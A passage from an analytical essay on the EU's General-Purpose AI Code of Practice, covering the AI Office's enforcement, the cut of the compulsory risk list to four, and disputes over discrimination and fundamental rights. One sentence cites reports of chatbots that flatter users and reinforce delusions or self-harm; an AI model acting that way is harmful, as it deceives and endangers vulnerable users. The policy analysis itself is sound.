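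These people now have more work. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Uuk, who also led the academic review of systemic risks, describes an open letter whose signatories want the EU to be able to verify what companies tell it, since the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. Checking those declarations would take still more technical staff.

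The nine also asked for a technical foresight unit. They had seen that the AI Office's staff were excellent but always working to urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI and think about what it meant for the office. The European Commission lists six units in the AI Office, and none is called a foresight unit. But the office does at least part of this work, since in November 2026 it presented a survey of technological developments to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

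Finally, the nine wanted the AI Office to be much more active internationally, because companies' reports would give it information that no other regulator had. The EU has become more active at the political level. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes the EU as backing a plan by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety, despite American resistance. But the nine specifically recommended that the AI Office use what it learns from companies in its work with other governments, while protecting trade secrets, and very little of that would be visible to the public.

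## Why are only four risks compulsory, and who objects?

The drafters cut the compulsory list from six risks to four between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text has the same four. The most disputed cut was large-scale discrimination. Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the European Commission about the treatment of fundamental rights. Other critics thought the drafters had kept the wrong risks.

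### How the list changed

The table compares the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the second draft by Oliver and colleagues, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the final text.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence; CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
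| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | On the list of sources of risk |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | "For potential consideration" | Company must consider it |
| Privacy and other fundamental rights | Optional | Company must consider them | "For potential consideration" | Company must consider them |

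Automated AI research means models doing the work of AI researchers, which could speed up progress unpredictably. In the second draft, the drafters stopped listing it separately but still required companies to address it as part of a compulsory risk. They also clarified that a capability is not a risk in itself.

Coverage of discrimination shrank much more between the second and third drafts. The second draft covered illegal discrimination against large numbers of people, for example when a bias passes from one model into many products. In the third draft, non-discrimination was only an example in the optional list, along with privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. That draft's definition of manipulation still mentioned exploiting people because of protected characteristics.

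Manipulation stayed on the list under much the same name, but its definition changed. The first draft included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge", all of which can happen without intent. The final definition requires a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, so the compulsory list no longer covers a model that misleads millions of people by accident.

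The third draft also made it more important whether a risk was on the list. The second draft had required a company to define risk tiers, including an unacceptable one, for every systemic risk it identified. The third required tiers only for the four risks on the list. Companies therefore no longer had to assess discrimination or define an unacceptable tier for it.

### Does the law require a short list?

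Zacherl and eight others drafted the Safety and Security Chapter. In the third draft, they gave two reasons for dropping risks from the compulsory list. They had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other laws dealt better with some of the dropped risks, even though they considered those risks serious. These are joint explanations, so they don't show what Zacherl personally thought about discrimination.

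Eight of the AI Act's negotiators rejected the first reason in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president. Seven had negotiated for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas had represented the member states during Spain's Council presidency. They wrote that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become "entirely voluntary", which they had never intended. They worried, for instance, about a leading provider adopting extreme political positions or making election manipulation easier. In April 2025, campaign groups and academics made similar complaints in a joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), which dates the negotiators' letter to 25 March.

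Their legal argument is that a model's capabilities or reach determine whether the duties apply to it, but once they apply, the provider must assess every kind of harm in the definition of systemic risk, including harm to fundamental rights. In their view, the drafters had confused the test for which models are covered with the test for which risks must be assessed.

However, Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The negotiators quoted other parts of the definition in their letter but not this one. If every large risk from a covered model counted, the phrase would be almost redundant, because the Act already uses capabilities elsewhere to determine which models are covered.

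However, the narrow reading also fits awkwardly with the Commission's power to designate a model because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models. The number of users is one of the criteria, and it would be strange to designate a model for its wide use and then let the provider ignore the harms that result from it.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguished three readings of "specific". Under the strictest, a risk qualifies only if weaker models don't pose that category of risk at all. This would exclude many risks, probably including biological weapons, since older models pose some risk there too. Under the loosest, a risk qualifies if it comes from abilities the most advanced models have, such as writing text, even if every other model has them as well, so discrimination would easily qualify. Under the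 middle reading, a risk is systemic if the most advanced models make it significantly larger than weaker models do.

The three researchers criticize the Code and would prefer a broader law, but they concluded that the middle reading fits the Act best. One of their reasons is that, under the AI Office's guidelines, high-impact capabilities go beyond ordinary text or image generation.

This concession helps the drafters only up to a point. The middle reading requires comparing frontier models with weaker ones on each risk, and the result for discrimination isn't obvious in advance. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights organisation CDT, cites research in which larger models could be more prejudiced against African-American English, even though they understood the dialect better. One finding about one dialect doesn't make discrimination in general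 a frontier risk, but it is the kind of comparison the middle reading requires, and it counts against the drafters.

The second draft also suggests that the law did not settle the matter. In December 2024 Oliver and colleagues explained how they had chosen the risks, starting with whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. They also weighed practical considerations, such as whether international frameworks recognised the risk and whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it. Their list included discrimination, but three months later it no longer did, although the AI Act had not changed.

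International practice gives some support to both sides. Recital 110, which explains the definition of systemic risk, mentions CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control and disinformation, so all four specified risks have some basis in it. But it also mentions harmful bias, discrimination and privacy. CDT argued that the third draft was inconsistent with the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which covers privacy and environmental risks. CDT overstated its case by adding that the draft omitted the environment altogether, since the environment was on the optional list.

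The legal argument justifies a filter, and the four compulsory risks are a defensible choice under that filter, but the argument doesn't rule out other choices.

### Would other laws cover the rest?

CDT answered the drafters' second reason in detail, law by law:

- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that only sells its model to other businesses can fall outside it.
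- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.
- The General Data Protection Regulation applies to some models, but whether it covers a particular one depends on a case-by-case judgement of how anonymous the model is.
- The AI Act's rules for finished products depend on what the product does. Even for a "high-risk" product, the maker only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or through technical information.

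The last point matters most for discrimination. A recruitment firm that builds on someone else's model can test its own product, but it can't retrain the model, and under the third draft it would have received little information about the training data by default. CDT concluded that the whole burden of dealing with discrimination would fall on the companies least able to do so.

CDT makes a good case that there are gaps, but the model's provider may not be able to fill them alone, since it often doesn't know which employers will use the model or for which jobs. Both companies probably have to do something. The drafters' reply has become weaker since March 2025 because it relied partly on the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed.

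Hacker and colleagues describe how Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X. The drafters could point out that the Digital Services Act applies here, since X is a very large platform under that law. But the researchers also note that much weaker image models can "undress" people in photographs. A provider could therefore argue that this harm isn't specific to frontier models, however many people it affects. This is a real drawback of the narrow reading, and the negotiators could fairly say that they had not meant to write such a law.

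### Are the four risks too speculative?

Other critics objected to what was on the list. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the AI Office to separate "actual" from "speculative" risk in its *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation*, written before there was a draft. It argued that researchers should study possible future dangers, but that companies' duties should focus on dangers people have already observed. It also wanted the Code to follow internationally agreed lists of risks.

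These two requests are hard to reconcile, because the international lists already included loss of control and biological weapons, for which there was little observed harm in 2024. The AI Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so the drafters could not have considered only harms that had already happened. And waiting for the first case of a harm like an engineered pandemic would mean acting too late to prevent it. If the drafters had applied the think tank's test strictly, they might well have kept discrimination and dropped loss of control, which is nearly the reverse of what they did.

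Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing AI models, made the objection more fully in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft. It called loss of control speculative and CBRN a remote concern, and thought manipulation depended too much on context for anyone to measure in a model. It worried most about unintended harm from companies using immature AI in many places at once. One example was a failure in AI-written code that causes a global outage, like the one that followed a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024. Another was a model that badly summarises people's circumstances for officials deciding on their benefits.

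Hugging Face proposed sorting risks by how the harm comes about instead:

- using AI inappropriately in critical settings;
- weaknesses in information security that come with scale, such as models that absorb large amounts of personal data;
- making existing kinds of abuse much cheaper, for instance by searching terabytes of stolen data for passwords.

This scheme is useful because each type of harm suggests its own remedy. The first type would also cover accidents that the four specified risks largely miss. The argument about remoteness is weaker now, because models have become far more capable since December 2024 and a judgement made then about which risks were remote is a poor guide to which are remote today. Hugging Face still objected to the selected risks when it commented on the third draft, but it welcomed the plan for regular updates, which would let companies concentrate on nearer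 dangers instead of predicting the technology years ahead.

Hugging Face also suspected that the drafters chose the listed risks because large developers already worked on them and would easily agree to them. The drafters more or less confirmed that this was a consideration. In an explainer quoted by 5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories, they wanted to make it "as easy as possible" to comply with a framework that many companies were already using. The explainer, on Zacherl's website, is another joint text.

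The campaigners replied that only one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that those of Google and Meta left out bias and discrimination. A list modelled on these frameworks would have the same gaps.

Familiarity is still a decent reason to make a risk compulsory. If companies don't know how to test for a risk, requiring them to do so mostly produces paperwork. But familiarity doesn't favour the four compulsory risks over discrimination, because researchers were measuring bias in AI long before they had any tests for loss of control.

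### Does the final text answer the negotiators?

The final text addresses the procedural part of the negotiators' complaint. Companies must now search for risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole and analyse what they find, so this work is no longer entirely voluntary.

Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, went further and welcomed a final version that "does not distinguish between systemic risks". That description is too generous, since Appendix 1.4 still singles out four risks. But they were right that the wider search could matter in practice. They mentioned reports of chatbots that flatter users and reinforce delusions or self-harm, which a company would have to consider as a risk to mental health.

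The final text also differs less from the third draft than it appears to. Under that draft, according to CDT, companies already had to consider reasonably foreseeable risks from the optional list, but were to select them only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities. The final text keeps this condition, though it makes the search for risks more structured and drops the discouraging heading.

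The negotiators wrote that the most important providers "must assess and mitigate" risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Under the final text, however, a company can follow every step in good faith, decide that discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced models, and assess only the four compulsory risks. The company makes this decision itself and has a financial interest in the outcome. Hacker and colleagues say it is uncertain whether this route will lead providers and the AI Office to consider discrimination or environmental harm in practice.

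On substance, the negotiators got perhaps half of what they wanted. The AI Office could close some of the gap without changing the legal definition by asking each signatory why it dropped any of the examples in Appendix 1.1. Weak reasons would be easier to spot when compared with better ones from other companies.

### What the chapter adds to company practice

Supporters of the chapter mostly praise its method and say less about the choice of four risks. CSET judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary published two days after the final text, predicted that it would probably move companies towards safer practices.

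Campos said he had never seen such good taxonomies of dangerous capabilities, propensities and affordances. Appendix 1.3 contains these lists of sources of risk, and Working Group 2's subject matter is most visible there. The lists are useful even to someone who thinks the compulsory list is too short, because they include discriminatory bias as a propensity.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was less enthusiastic about the third draft. It thought the draft largely drew on what companies already did or had promised, and would for now work better as a compliance tool than as a way to raise standards. But it saw considerable value in turning scattered practices into a shared standard.

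This conflicts with CSET's view less than it seems. Most of the individual practices already existed, but few companies followed all of them, and a company could abandon a voluntary promise whenever it became inconvenient. The chapter combines the practices and gives a regulator a reason to check them. That is a big improvement for the four risks that companies already took seriously, but a much smaller one for the risks they had left out.

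### Signatories and enforcement

Most of the leading Western developers signed. Besides the companies Campos named, the French developer Mistral AI committed to signing by 30 July 2025, according to a web page titled *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta was the only one of the largest companies to refuse, according to Torchio and Goodger.

5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories had feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign. The number of signatures is consistent with that, but companies may also have signed because they found the Code reasonable. Nobody can tell how many would have refused if discrimination had stayed on the list.

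There is little public sign yet of companies going beyond the four compulsory risks, which are also OpenAI's key risk categories. Companies may still cover other risks in their unpublished Model Reports.

The signatories and the Commission have also discussed the specified risks in a Signatory Taskforce, which considers how to apply the Code. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the taskforce's third meeting covered harmful manipulation and the forecasting of future capabilities. One idea was to combine several companies' estimates into a single industry forecast. This could make it harder for any one company to be conveniently optimistic, but averaging would not correct a blind spot that the companies share.

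The AI Office was lenient for the first year. Torchio and Goodger describe a grace period for signatories that released models after 2 August 2025. The AI Office's formal requests for information, which began in August 2026, could also cover the candidate risks that companies considered and dropped.

The next review of the Code is due by 2027, and Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to use it to add more risks to the list, including discrimination. By then the AI Office should have up to two years of Model Reports, enough to see whether the open search has led any company to identify a risk beyond the four compulsory ones.
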